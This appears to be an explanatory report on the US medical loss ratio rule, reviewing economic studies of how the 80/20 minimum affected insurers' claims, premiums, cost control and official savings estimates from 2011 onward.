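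The studies disagree mostly because they cover different lines of business. In 2011, insurers collected roughly $298 billion in premiums in the three regulated markets, only $29 billion of it from individual policies. If the ratio in the individual market rose by 5 percentage points and nothing else changed, the ratio for all three markets would rise by only about half a point. Company-wide accounts also include Medicare and Medicaid business, which would dilute the change further. A median can instead exaggerate the change, because it gives small insurers the same weight as large ones.

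Day and colleagues used the average of three years before the rule as their baseline, so an unusual 2010 would affect their result less than if they had used 2010 alone. But their before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened to these companies without the rule.

An insurer's ratio can appear to improve even if its spending has not changed when an analyst compares its old ratio with one from the more generous federal formula. Day and colleagues avoided this problem by using the old definition throughout. But the difference in definitions does not explain why they disagree with McCue and Hall, whose estimate of the fall in overhead for 2012 also leaves out the federal adjustments.

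Together, the studies suggest that the rule reduced overhead among for-profit insurers in the individual market but had little effect on the biggest companies as a whole. Some of the measured change may come from insurers leaving the market. The number with at least 1,000 individual-market members fell by 11 percent in 2012. If insurers with low ratios were more likely to leave, the median ratio would rise even if the remaining insurers' ratios stayed the same.

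### Did insurers above the minimum move down towards it?

A legal minimum might also affect insurers that already exceed it. An insurer with a ratio of 88 percent could spend less on care, or charge more for the same care, and keep the difference without owing a rebate, as long as it stayed at or above the minimum. *Health Insurers' Claims and Premiums Under the Affordable Care Act* (Callaghan, Plummer and Wempe, 2020) looked for this effect in federal filings from 2011 to 2015. Its sample shrank from 2,075 plans in 2011 to 1,748 in 2015, as the number of for-profit plans fell by 20 percent and non-profit plans grew by 4 percent.

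They found that plans below the minimum tended to raise their ratios and plans above it tended to lower theirs. They interpret the decline as a deliberate effort by insurers to increase profits. They found that 52 percent of plans that missed the minimum in a given year later met it, while 14 percent of plans that met it later fell below it.

Chance could produce much the same pattern, through what statisticians call regression to the mean. An insurer that aims for 85 percent every year might end up anywhere between 79 and 91, depending on how many customers fall ill. Its ratio will probably fall after a year at 90 and rise after a year at 79, even if the insurer changes nothing.

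The 52 and 14 percent figures do not rule it out. If both rates applied every year, the share of plans missing the minimum would stay at 21 percent, because about 11 percent of all plans would rise above the minimum each year and about 11 percent would fall below it.

To separate chance from strategy, a researcher needs to know each insurer's usual ratio. An insurer that normally runs at 84 percent might record 82 one year. Its ratio should then go back up if the low year was chance, but keep falling if the insurer is aiming for the minimum. Callaghan and colleagues had no comparable data from before 2011, when insurers did not yet have to file federal ratios, so they could not compare these movements with earlier ordinary fluctuations.

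Cicala and colleagues classified insurers by their average ratio over five earlier years, so one unusual year had little influence. Regression to the mean also cannot explain the fall in low-ratio coverage from 52 to 30 percent, because it moves individual insurers up and down every year but leaves the overall distribution roughly unchanged. Above 80 percent, however, the distribution for 2013 was close to the one for 2010. If many individual-market insurers had been cutting their ratios towards the minimum by then, that part of the distribution should have shifted too.

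The evidence that insurers aimed for the minimum is better for 2017. Hall and McCue write that state regulators let individual-market insurers target the lowest permitted ratio when setting that year's premiums, to help them recover from their losses. So insurers sometimes treat the minimum as a goal, but Callaghan and colleagues' results do not establish that they generally did so between 2011 and 2015.

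### Why small rebates prove little

CMS has cited both rebates and the lack of them as signs of success. Its *Health care law results in $2.4 billion in consumer rebates on premiums* (2015) celebrated the money insurers had paid back and the fall in the number of people due a refund, from 6.8 million for 2013 to 5.5 million for 2014. Day and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the early rebates, which they put at less than 0.1 percent of private insurers' revenue.

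Rebates had large effects on some companies even though the national total was small. In the individual market, 29 insurers paid rebates for 2017 averaging $140 per member, which reduced their combined profit from $503 million to $371 million. One of them, HMO Minnesota, had a profit margin of 26.7 percent and owed its members $481 each.

A rebate measures only the shortfall that remains after an insurer has responded to the rule. Suppose an insurer must spend 80 percent of premiums on claims and quality improvement, but it charges $100 and spends $70 on claims. If it changes nothing, it owes $10. It can avoid the rebate by cutting its premium to $87.50, which saves its customers $12.50. It can also keep charging $100 and spend $80 on claims, either by covering more care or only by paying higher prices for the same care. Or it can reclassify $10 of overhead as quality improvement, and customers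 get nothing. The rebate is zero in all three of these cases, as it is for an insurer that spent 85 percent all along.

CMS has tried to measure the wider benefit by calculating what premiums would have been for current claims at insurers' pre-2011 ratios. In the example, this method gives the right answer if the insurer cut its premium. If claims rose to $80 instead, dividing $80 by the old ratio of 70 percent gives a premium of about $114, so CMS would count a saving of about $14 even though customers still pay $100.

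## Why might a minimum spending share reward higher spending?

The minimum ratio limits an insurer's overhead and profit as a percentage of premiums, but not in dollars. An insurer in the individual market that spends exactly 80 percent of its premiums on claims keeps the other 20 percent, or 25 cents for every dollar of claims. If its claims rise from $80 to $88 and it raises its premium from $100 to $110, it still meets the minimum, and the amount it keeps rises from $20 to $22. With an 85 percent minimum, the insurer can keep another 17.6 cents for each extra dollar of claims. These figures leave out taxes and spending on quality improvement.

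The insurer gets this money only if it can raise its premium and customers will pay the increase. At the 80 percent minimum, the premium has to rise by $1.25 for each extra dollar of claims.

Even with a fixed premium, the rule can remove the reward for controlling costs. The insurer with $79 in claims on $100 of premiums already owes a $1 rebate. Suppose it spends 50 cents checking hospital bills, which cuts its claims by $2. Its profit would rise by $1.50 without the rule, but the rule raises its rebate by $2, leaving it 50 cents worse off. Cicala and colleagues point out that an insurer in this position pays the whole cost of keeping claims below $80 and gets none of the benefit.

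Cost padding means letting costs rise, or not working to lower them, because a regulation ties permitted earnings to costs. An insurer can do this without fraud or a plan to waste money, for example by employing fewer people to negotiate with hospitals or approving expensive treatments more readily.

Under an 80 percent minimum, an insurer that charges $100 and spends $70 on claims keeps $20 whether it pays a $10 rebate or lets its claims rise to $80. The insurer may prefer higher claims, because it can save on the staff who hold claims down or attract customers with a more generous plan. It could also comply by cutting its premium to $87.50, but it would then keep $17.50 per customer and need about 14 percent more customers to keep as much in total.

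### Regulated utilities

Economists had studied a similar problem in utilities long before the ACA. Regulators usually let a utility charge enough to cover its running costs and earn a set return on its capital, such as power lines and buildings. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a company with $10 billion of capital and a permitted return of 8 percent, which can collect $800 million a year for its lenders and shareholders. If the company can raise money at 6 percent, its capital costs $600 million a year and it gains the other $200 million. Another $1 billion of capital would increase that gain by $20 million a year, even if customers had little use for it.

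Averch and Johnson (1962), in *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint*, showed that a monopoly regulated in this way uses too much capital relative to labour, so it does not produce its output at the lowest possible cost. For example, it might replace equipment that it could repair more cheaply. They applied the theory to telephone and telegraph companies. In an extreme form of this behaviour, called gold plating, a company buys overpriced or useless equipment to increase the capital on which it earns a return.

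Economists long considered the evidence for this effect weak. More recently, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that companies allowed to earn one percentage point more on shareholders' money had 2 to 4 percent more capital, although most of the excess cost to customers came from the high return itself.

Cicala and colleagues show that a minimum loss ratio has the same mathematical form as Averch and Johnson's limit, with claims in place of capital. Under both rules, a company is allowed to earn more when a cost it partly controls rises. Capital is only one of a utility's costs, so the limit mainly distorts how the utility combines capital and labour. But claims make up most of an insurer's costs, so the MLR rule can weaken its incentive to hold down total costs.

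Utility regulators can also refuse to let a company recover imprudent spending. CMS can check whether an insurer's payment was for medical care, but the MLR rule gives it no power to exclude a payment because the price was too high. On the other hand, a utility usually has no competitors and can apply for higher prices when its costs rise. An insurer has to persuade customers to pay, and it bears the loss if claims exceed its forecast.

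*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that regulatory delay can give a utility more reason to control its costs, because its profit depends on those costs until regulators change its prices. An insurer below the minimum has less time to benefit from a saving, because it has to return the money in its next rebate. If its three-year average is still above the minimum, however, it can keep the saving.

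Many regulators have since replaced limits on utilities' returns with price caps. A price cap lets a company's prices rise with an index, often minus an allowance for expected productivity gains, and the company keeps what it saves by cutting costs. Harrington accepts that the MLR rule preserves some of this incentive to cut costs, since insurers that meet the minimum can keep the profit they gain from becoming more efficient.

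### A model of cost-cutting effort

Cicala and colleagues' model has a single insurer with no competitors. The insurer chooses a price p for each unit of coverage, and customers buy less coverage as the price rises. If the insurer does nothing to control costs, each unit costs it b in claims. It can lower that cost to b − e through effort e, such as negotiating with hospitals. Each further dollar of savings takes more work than the last, and the cost of the work counts as overhead. With q(p) for the number of units customers buy, the insurer chooses p and e to maximise

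profit = [p − (b − e)] × q(p) − cost of effort

The rule adds the condition that (b − e) ≥ k × p, where k is the minimum ratio. If k is 80 percent and a unit costs $60 in claims, the insurer can charge at most $75.

Without the rule, cutting the cost of each unit by $1 earns the insurer an extra $1 on every unit it sells. If the insurer would otherwise fall below the minimum, the rule means it also has to cut its price by $1.25. It then keeps 20 percent of its revenue however high its claims are, so the saving helps it only if the lower price attracts enough sales to increase total revenue. Because it gains less from savings than it would without the rule, it puts less effort into cutting costs, and each unit costs more.

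The rule could raise or lower the price. It reduces the markup the insurer can charge on a given cost, which lowers the price, but weaker effort raises the cost to which the markup applies. Consider a market in which customers buy 100 − p units at a price of $p. Without the rule, the insurer pays $60 in claims per unit and charges $80, so its ratio is 75 percent. The table shows what happens when the insurer has to reach a ratio of 80 percent.

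| Situation | Claims per unit | Price per unit | Units sold | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum ratio | $60.00 | $80.00 | 20.0 | $1,200 |
| 80 percent minimum, costs cannot change | $60.00 | $75.00 | 25.0 | $1,500 |
| 80 percent minimum, costs respond a little | $62.86 | $78.57 | 21.4 | $1,347 |
| 80 percent minimum, costs respond more | $64.62 | $80.77 | 19.2 | $1,243 |
| 80 percent minimum, costs respond most | $65.81 | $82.26 | 17.7 | $1,168 |

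In the last three rows, a unit would cost $70, $80 and $90 without effort, and effort costs e², e²/2 and e²/3 respectively. An insurer that relies more on effort to keep its costs down lets them rise further when the reward shrinks.

If costs can't change, the rule works much as its supporters hoped. The price falls by $5, people buy more coverage, and total claims rise by a quarter as a result. The insurer's premium revenue also rises, from $1,600 to $1,875. As costs become more responsive, the price cut shrinks and then becomes a price increase.

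Cicala and colleagues conclude that total claims rise whenever the rule binds. This must be true if the price falls, since people buy more coverage and each unit costs at least as much as before. But their proof doesn't cover every case in which the price rises. In the last row of the table, the price rises so much that the drop in sales outweighs the higher cost of each unit, and total claims fall.

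The model treats all customers as identical. Cicala and colleagues note that a real insurer could also raise its ratio by trying less hard to avoid people with expensive illnesses. Its claims would rise even if each patient cost no more to treat.

### Bargaining over medical prices

An insurer's claims depend heavily on the prices it negotiates with hospitals and doctors. Zhao (2021), in *Medical Loss Ratio Regulation and Insurer Pricing*, models this in two stages. The insurer first agrees on a price with a hospital or doctor, then sets its premiums. Both sides know the minimum ratio and how customers will respond to premiums. The agreed price depends on how much each side gains from a deal and on its bargaining power.

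Suppose an insurer can bargain its expected medical bill down to $70 per customer and wants to charge a premium of $100. With an 80 percent minimum, it can charge only $87.50 and keep $17.50. If it agrees to pay the hospital $76 instead, it can charge $95 and keep $19. The hospital gets $6 more, the insurer $1.50 more, and the customer pays the whole $7.50. The insurer gains from this only if few customers leave because of the higher premium.

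An insurer with little bargaining power might already pay the hospital $85 and charge $100. Its ratio is above the minimum, so the rule doesn't affect its negotiations. In Zhao's model, the rule therefore discourages the insurers best able to negotiate low medical prices from doing so. The rule could raise or lower premiums, depending on how customers respond to price.

Higher medical prices can also cost patients money directly. Someone who owes 20 percent of a hospital bill pays $200 if the price is $1,000 and $220 if it is $1,100. This increase would not show up in an analysis of premiums alone.

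Zhao simplifies the market by treating all its hospitals and doctors as one provider. Insurers would have more bargaining power if the model included several providers, but Zhao argues that the rule would still prevent agreements at low prices. Zhao's estimates for the ACA exchanges support the model, although they rely on inferred prices because insurers rarely disclose the prices they negotiate.

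Zhao's model and Cicala and colleagues' model both predict higher costs, but the extra money may go to different places. In Zhao's model, it goes to hospitals and doctors as higher prices for the same treatment. If insurers make less effort to control costs, as in Cicala and colleagues' model, they could also end up paying for more treatment, some of which might benefit patients.

### Where the incentive is weaker

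Competition limits cost padding, because an insurer that raises its premium to cover higher claims risks losing customers to a cheaper rival. Competition also makes the rule less likely to bind. In the simplest version of Cicala and colleagues' model, an insurer whose customers are very price-sensitive charges a small markup, so its ratio is high even without regulation. An insurer would choose a ratio of 80 percent if a 1 percent price increase reduced its sales by 5 percent. The rule would bind only if customers were less sensitive than that, in which case the insurer could also raise its premium without losing many of them.

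Many American insurance markets have little competition. *Competition in Health Insurance Markets* (Gaynor and Starc, 2026) reports that in 2023 the largest insurer in the average state had 53 percent of the individual market, 65 percent of the small-group market and 64 percent of the large-group market. New insurers struggle to enter because hospitals have little reason to give low prices to a company with few customers.

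State regulators may also block the premium increases that make padding profitable. Before the ACA, almost half the states could reject a proposed increase, while most others let insurers go ahead after filing a justification, according to *Going into the Affordable Care Act* (Karaca-Mandic, Abraham and colleagues, 2018). The ACA required insurers to justify large increases publicly, and HHS initially set the threshold at 10 percent. HHS could not block these increases under the ACA, but an insurer with unreasonable increases could lose access to the exchanges.

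However, this review mainly compares premiums with expected costs. If an insurer has agreed to pay hospitals more, its expected costs really are higher, which supports its request for a higher premium. A regulator would have to question the hospital prices to prevent this kind of padding.

The rule also has less effect on insurers well above the minimum, because they can keep what they save. Many insurers were in this position when the rule began, so they still had good reason to control costs.

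Insurers only slightly above the minimum face more uncertainty, because they don't know at the start of the year how high their claims will be. If an insurer has a 25% chance of finishing below the minimum, cutting its claims by $1 gains it about 75 cents on average. Cicala and colleagues expect this uncertainty to matter most for small insurers, whose claims vary more.

### Harrington's predictions

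Harrington predicted in 2013 that the rule would lead insurers to spend less on controlling medical costs. Without the rule, an insurer should keep spending on cost control until the last dollar spent reduces its expected claims by a dollar. If the insurer has to pay part of each saving to customers as a rebate, it should stop sooner.

Preventing fraud can make it harder for an insurer to reach the minimum. An insurer can count the cost of detecting fraud only up to the amount it recovers. If it stops a false bill before paying it, it recovers nothing, so the cost of that work counts as overhead, and its spending on claims is lower too. Harrington expected insurers to spend more on activities that count as quality improvement, including reviewing some treatments before patients receive them. The regulation does not give the same credit for reviews during or after treatment.

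Harrington also expected some insurers to raise premiums, partly because they pay rebates after good years but can't recover their losses after bad ones. An insurer could respond by setting a high premium and planning to return some of it in most years. Customers would then pay more at the start and bear more of the risk.

The credibility adjustment was designed to prevent only some of the rebates that result from chance. The NAIC's consultants simulated a year's claims 5,000 times for insurers of different sizes, and the NAIC chose adjustments that would leave an insurer aiming for exactly the minimum with a one in four chance of owing a rebate. The simulations assumed that insurers knew the true range of likely costs when they set their premiums. In practice, insurers have to estimate that range, so Harrington argued that the real risk was higher. Averaging over three years reduces the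 risk but does not protect an insurer that misjudges a general trend in medical costs.

The limit on profit could discourage innovation. Many attempts to find better ways of organising care fail, so an insurer needs large profits from its successes to make the investment worthwhile. Harrington predicted that insurers would avoid some risky projects if they had to return much of the gain. Small insurers would also find compliance costs harder to bear, and more of them would merge with larger companies or leave the market. The remaining insurers would then face less competition, which would make it easier for them to pad their spending.

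CBO was slightly more optimistic about premiums. In a 2012 estimate that Harrington cites, it projected that the rule would reduce them by about 0.5 percent on average over the next few years, and by about 0.1 percent by the end of ten years.

### The case for limiting markups

A low ratio can be a sign that an insurer faces little competition and is charging too much. Karaca-Mandic, Abraham and Simon (2015), in *Is the Medical Loss Ratio a Good Target Measure for Regulation*, examined the individual market from 2001 to 2009 and found that insurers with monopoly power had lower ratios. They found no evidence that administrative costs were lower in markets with less competition, so customers did not seem to be getting more efficient insurance. The results suggest regulators could use the ratio to identify market power.

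In the fixed-cost row of the earlier table, an insurer with a monopoly charges $80 for coverage that costs it $60, and the rule forces the price down to $75. Even if the insurer's costs rise a little, customers still pay less than before. Critics of the rule therefore have to show that costs rise enough to cancel the benefit of the smaller markup, and the models alone aren't enough to determine whether they do.

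The ratio is an imperfect measure of market power, because it also depends on the kind of insurance a company sells. Suppose one plan costs $500 a month and pays $400 in claims, while a plan with a high deductible costs $250 and pays $175. The first plan has a ratio of 80 percent and leaves its insurer $100 for overhead and profit, while the second has a lower ratio, 70 percent, but leaves its insurer $75. Some costs, such as billing, are similar for every policy, so they take up a larger share of a low premium. Harrington warned that the rule could drive out low-premium plans even though some customers prefer them. Karaca-Mandic and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratio captures differences between products and companies poorly.

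Higher claims could benefit customers if an insurer with little competition had been refusing to cover useful treatment. Cicala and colleagues therefore do not judge whether the rule makes people better or worse off overall. *Provider-sponsored insurers, medical loss ratios, and quality ratings in ACA marketplaces* describes the same problem with the ratio, which rises whether an insurer pays for better care or only for more expensive care.

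## What happened to medical claims and premiums?

An insurer below the minimum can raise its ratio by charging less or by spending more on claims. Cicala and colleagues examined nine years of insurers' accounts and found that insurers mostly spent more on claims. They concluded that premiums did not change, but their estimates do not rule out a modest fall.

### Comparing insurers above and below the minimum

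The data come from insurers' annual filings with the NAIC for 2005 to 2013. Cicala and colleagues stopped at 2013 because the exchanges transformed the individual market in 2014. Their sample for that market has 184 insurers and 1,417 observations, each covering one insurer in one state for one year. It leaves out insurers with fewer than 1,000 customers and California, where most insurers do not file with the NAIC.

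The researchers sorted insurers by their average medical loss ratio from 2006 to 2010. Insurers whose average was below the coming federal minimum would have to change, and the others served as a comparison group. The researchers measured how the gap between the two groups changed once the rule took effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a national rise in hospital prices.

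The groups looked quite different before the rule. These are averages for the individual market from 2005 to 2010:

| | Insurers below the minimum | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of claims to premiums | 71% | 87% |
| Yearly premium per customer | $2,329 | $2,589 |
| Yearly claims per customer | $1,645 | $2,259 |
| Left for overhead and profit | $684 | $330 |

Insurers with low medical loss ratios charged premiums 10 percent lower than the others, but their claims were 27 percent lower. They also tended to be larger and to face less competition. They may have used their size to negotiate low medical prices and then kept much of the savings.

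### How much claims rose

After 2010, the ratios of low-ratio insurers rose by 7.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. They had averaged about 8 points below the minimum, so the increase closed most of the gap. These insurers' claims per customer rose by 6.8 percent and their premiums fell by 2.5 percent, relative to the comparison group and to earlier trends.

| Change at low-ratio insurers | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | All three years |
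|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (percentage points) | +6.6 | +8.2 | +9.4 | +7.3 |
| Claims per customer (percent) | +4.8 | +9.5 | +11.2 | +6.8 |
| Premium per customer (percent) | −3.6 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.5 |

The model re-estimates the earlier trend when it fits a single effect for the whole period, so the last column is not an average of the other three.

The ratio is claims divided by premiums, so the three results should be consistent. The ratio's increase from 71.0 to 78.3 percent is about 9.8 log points, a scale close to percentages on which the effects of claims and premiums can be added. The estimated rise in claims (6.8) and fall in premiums (2.5) add up to 9.3, which is close to 9.8. Higher claims account for almost three quarters of the improvement in the ratio.

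That proportion grew over time, as the share of the improvement that came from lower premiums fell from more than 40 percent in 2011 to only about 7 percent by 2013. Cicala and colleagues suggest that an insurer can cut its premiums quickly but needs longer to change what it spends on care. Once its claims have risen, it can raise its premiums again.

At the earlier averages, a 6.8 percent increase in claims is about $112 per customer per year, and a 2.5 percent premium cut is $58. Low-ratio insurers in the sample covered 2.7 million people in 2010, so the extra claims would total roughly $300 million a year.

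### Did premiums really stay the same?

The estimates are too imprecise to support the firm statement "Premiums were unaffected," which ends the abstract of the published version, *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019). Premiums fell by an estimated 2.5 percent, with a standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 2.4 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. For claims, the standard error is 3.0 points and the interval runs from a rise of about 1 percent to one of about 13 percent.

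The data rule out the possibility that the ratio rose only because premiums fell. If claims had stayed the same, premiums would have had to fall by about 9 percent to produce the same increase, and a drop that large is outside the interval.

These estimates treat every insurer below the minimum alike, whether it was 1 point short or 20. Cicala and colleagues also estimated how the effects varied with the size of the shortfall. For every percentage point an insurer had been below the minimum, its claims rose by 0.70 percent and its premiums fell by 0.31 percent. The fall in premiums is statistically significant (standard error 0.15).

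The fall in premiums was largest in 2011, at 0.45 percent for each point an insurer was below the minimum, and shrank to 0.20 percent by 2013. For an insurer 8 points below the minimum, premiums would have been 3.6 percent lower in 2011 and 1.6 percent lower in 2013. The 2013 estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect had faded, because its confidence interval includes both zero and the full 2011 effect.

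Other analytical choices change the premium result more than the claims result. When the researchers compared insurers only with others in the same state and year, premiums at low-ratio insurers rose by 3.5 percent, with a standard error of 5.0, and claims rose by 14.6 percent. When they classified insurers by their ratios from 2008 to 2010 instead of 2006 to 2010, premiums fell by 4.3 percent and claims rose by 6.2 percent.

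Premiums probably fell a little at first, but it is unclear from the data whether the reduction lasted. The paper's main text is more cautious than its abstract, reporting "little evidence of a reduction in premiums". Insurers in competitive markets may have relied more on premium cuts, and those in concentrated markets more on higher claims, but the difference is not statistically significant.

### Employer coverage

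The results for employer coverage are much weaker. Cicala, Lieber and Marone's *Online Appendices* (2018) give estimates from 406 insurers and 3,295 observations. Ratios at low-ratio insurers rose by 1.5 percentage points, claims by 1.9 percent and premiums by 0.3 percent. Only the change in the ratio is statistically significant.

The published abstract reports that claims rose 2 percent, but the estimate has a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. The evidence that claims rose is slightly stronger when the analysis accounts for the size of each insurer's shortfall, but the result is still not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

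One would expect a small effect, because most group insurers already met the minimum. Filings before 2011 combined small and large groups, so it is also hard to tell which insurers were below a minimum.

### Weak points in the comparison

Claims and premiums at low-ratio insurers had been falling relative to the comparison group before 2011. Cicala and colleagues extended that decline forward in a straight line and measured the rule's effect as the difference from that line. If the decline would have slowed without the rule, this correction overstates the increase in claims and understates the fall in premiums.

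The correction can't explain the whole increase in claims, because claims also jumped in 2011 in the uncorrected data. Premiums were lower after 2011 in the uncorrected data, but the researchers could not tell whether the rule or the earlier trend was responsible.

The method also measures only differences between the two groups. If low-ratio insurers cut their premiums and their competitors matched the cuts, customers of both would benefit, but the gap between the groups would stay the same and the estimate would show no effect.

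Cicala and colleagues looked for such a response by using insurers in the 17 states with no low-ratio insurers as the benchmark. Relative to this benchmark, premiums fell by 5.1 percent at low-ratio insurers and by 4.0 percent at their competitors in the same states. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a market-wide price cut would produce this pattern, and the main comparison would miss most of it.

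Other parts of the ACA took effect at almost the same time. Insurers had to cover preventive care without charge, stop imposing lifetime limits on benefits and let young adults stay on their parents' plans until age 26. If low-ratio insurers had been selling less generous plans, the new benefits would have raised their claims more than other insurers' claims even without the MLR rule.

Cicala and colleagues checked whether low-ratio insurers had gained sicker customers and found no significant change in enrolment. Even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than existing ones to explain the rise in claims. This is good evidence against a large influx of sick customers, but it doesn't rule out that the new benefits raised claims among existing customers.

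The researchers also counted all non-profit insurers in the comparison group, whatever their ratios, because they believed the rule exempted non-profits. The federal requirements make no such exception. The paper cites a Congressional Research Service report on tax advantages that non-profits could lose from 2014, so the researchers may have mistaken this additional penalty for the only one that non-profits faced.

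Counting insurers that had to comply as unaffected would tend to hide part of the rule's effect, but it made little difference. When Cicala and colleagues remove non-profits, the sample shrinks to 126 insurers, the rise in claims goes from 6.8 to 7.9 percent, and the fall in premiums goes from 2.5 to 1.9 percent.

Weighting insurers differently changes the estimates more. The main estimates weight insurers by their number of customers, to reflect a typical customer's experience. If every insurer counts equally, claims rise by 14.9 percent and premiums by a statistically insignificant 1.0 percent, so smaller insurers seem to have increased their claims more.

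Zhao reports that Callaghan and colleagues also found that ratios rose mainly because claims rose. This finding offers limited support, because regression to the mean would also appear mainly in claims, which vary by chance more than premiums do.

### What the extra claims paid for

The claims in these data are payments by insurers, not total medical spending. If an insurer lowers a customer's deductible by $500, it may pay $500 more in claims while the customer pays $500 less. The hospital receives the same amount for the same treatment, but the customer has better insurance.

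Cicala and colleagues think the increase most likely came from a combination of more generous coverage and weaker cost control. They could not separate the two because they had no data on deductibles or other charges to patients. The NAIC's figures on doctor visits and hospital admissions were too erratic to show whether people received more care.

Administrative costs fell by about 14 percent at low-ratio insurers. This could mean that these insurers spent less on negotiating with hospitals or reviewing claims, but they could also have cut advertising or commissions. The estimate is imprecise and uses only one year of data from before the rule, 2010. Most of the reduction had disappeared by 2013.

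The saving on administrative costs was also small compared with the rise in claims. Administrative costs were 13 percent of premiums in 2010, so a 14 percent cut is worth less than 2 percent of premiums. Claims rose by almost 5 percent of premiums, too much for insurers to have produced just by relabelling their overhead.

### Medical prices on the exchanges

Zhao tried to measure the rule's effect on medical prices directly, using plans sold from 2014 to 2017 in states on the federal exchange. The exchanges opened three years after the rule began, so Zhao could not compare these plans with exchange plans from before the rule.

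Zhao instead estimated how customers respond to premiums and plan features, then used the bargaining model to infer the undisclosed medical prices that would explain insurers' premiums. Zhao treated the average medical cost per customer as a single price and assumed that the rule could directly affect only insurers that owed rebates.

Zhao estimated that the rule raised the average price of plans from insurers that owed rebates by $87, or 2.9 percent, from $2,953 to $3,039. The prices of other plans hardly changed. Only about 7 percent of the observations came from insurers that owed rebates, so the average increase across all plans was $6, or 0.2 percent.

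These numbers depend heavily on the model. An insurer can owe a rebate because its customers were unexpectedly healthy, and Zhao had no data from before the rule to show how the same insurer behaved without it.

Zhao estimates that patients in the affected plans paid an extra $62.8 million a year out of pocket, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. There were about 200 such plans a year, and the average plan in the sample had about 2,700 customers. At $87 per customer, the whole price increase would be about $47 million, including the part insurers paid. The affected plans would have to be much larger than average for the $62.8 million estimate to be right.

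In a simpler version without bargaining, Zhao reports that the rule raised costs at the affected insurers by 9.7 percent relative to the revenue from an additional customer. The paper's own formula gives a much smaller number:

0.8 + 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.0568) = 1.012

That is an increase of 1.2 percent. The 0.8 is the minimum ratio, and 0.0568 is Zhao's estimate of how strongly the rule constrains these insurers.

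Zhao also simulated a market with 100,000 potential customers and three insurers, each selling one plan. The table gives averages across the three.

| Simulated market | Medical price | Premium | People insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum ratio | $2,720 | $2,610 | 52,500 |
| 80 percent minimum, medical prices fixed | $2,720 | $2,380 | 54,100 |
| 80 percent minimum, medical prices negotiated | $4,260 | $3,730 | 49,300 |

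When medical prices are fixed, the rule saves each customer more than $200 and more people buy insurance. But when insurers can negotiate, medical prices rise by 57 percent and premiums by 43 percent.

Those increases are far larger than any in the real data. In the simulation, all three insurers would have had ratios of about 73 percent without the rule, so the rule forces all of them to change at once. Their customers cannot switch to a competitor that already met the minimum, whereas most real exchange customers could. The simulation shows how bargaining could turn a price cut into a price increase, but it is a poor guide to what the rule has cost.

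### The government's savings estimates

While economists were finding higher claims, HHS calculated that consumers had saved $3.9 billion for 2012, according to CMS's *Consumers saved $3.9 billion on premiums in 2012* (2013). Rebates made up $500 million of this. The other $3.4 billion was an estimate of how much higher premiums would otherwise have been, or about $44 for each of 77.8 million customers.

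A year later, the White House (2014) put the savings since 2011 at $9 billion and credited "the 80/20 rule and other reforms". The $9 billion is about 1 percent of the premiums insurers collected in the three markets over three years.

Officials divided each year's claims by insurers' old ratios, so their estimates assume that the rule had no effect on claims. The findings of Cicala and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption.

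For an average low-ratio insurer, the official method would report a saving of $216, although the customer's premium fell by only $58. These insurers started with average claims of $1,645 and an average premium of $2,329. A 6.8 percent rise takes claims to $1,757, and a 2.5 percent cut takes the premium to $2,271. Dividing the new claims by the old ratio gives a hypothetical premium of $2,487, which is $216 more than the new premium.

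The rest of the reported saving comes from higher claims. Some of it may be a real benefit if customers received better coverage, but it is not money they saved on premiums.

Gary Cohen, a senior CMS official, similarly said that both rebates and premiums came down as insurers became more efficient, according to California Healthline's *U.S. Residents Saved $3.9B in 2012 Under MLR Provision, Sebelius Says*. He also gave some of the credit for lower premiums to other parts of the ACA that increased competition. But rebates also fall when claims rise.

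The White House also pointed out that overhead and profit in the individual market had fallen from 15.3 percent of premiums in 2011 to 11.7 percent in 2013. This comparison has the same weakness, since higher claims make overhead a smaller share of premiums even if insurers don't cut it.

McCue and Hall, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, gave a lower estimate of more than $5 billion in benefits from 2011 to 2013, according to the managed care journal AJMC. Their total adds rebates to reductions in overhead, so it does not depend on guessing what premiums would have been without the rule. Rebates for those years came to about $1.9 billion, which leaves roughly $3 billion in lower overhead that insurers may or may not have passed on to customers.

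### Premiums since 2011

Premiums have risen a great deal under the rule. In a September 2026 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, Zack Cooper and Stuart Craig found that growth in health spending accounted for over 90 percent of the growth in premiums in the three regulated markets from 2011 to 2024 (reported in Wicklund, 2026, *Health spending tied to rise in premiums, new study finds*).

Axios' *Insurer markups only a small part of premium increases* (2026) gives the average premium and the markup, which is the part of the premium that covers overhead and profit. The rest is health spending.

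| Yearly average per person | 2011 | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $4,008 | $7,151 | $3,143 (78%) |
| Health spending | $3,379 | $6,223 | $2,844 (84%) |
| Markup | $629 | $928 | $299 (48%) |

The markup fell from 15.7 to 13.0 percent of premiums. News reports give the drop as 18.6 to 14.9 percent of premiums, but those figures are percentages of health spending.

The markup still grew by $299, which the rule allows because it limits only the markup's share of premiums. Much of that increase was inflation. Premiums grew at twice the rate of inflation, according to Axios, which implies that general prices rose by about 39 percent and the markup grew by about 6 percent after inflation. Cooper told Axios that it was hard to judge whether the increase was justified, because it is unclear what the markups include.

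These figures are strong evidence that larger markups did not cause most of the rise in premiums. Eliminating the entire markup in 2024 would have reduced the average premium by only 13 percent, and it would have left insurers no money for operating costs.

The study doesn't test whether the MLR rule encouraged higher spending. It divides premiums into health spending and markup, so if an insurer agreed to pay a hospital more because of the rule, the extra money would count as health spending. We would also expect the markup share to fall whether the rule limited markups or led insurers to accept higher claims. The data begin in 2011, so they include no year without the rule.

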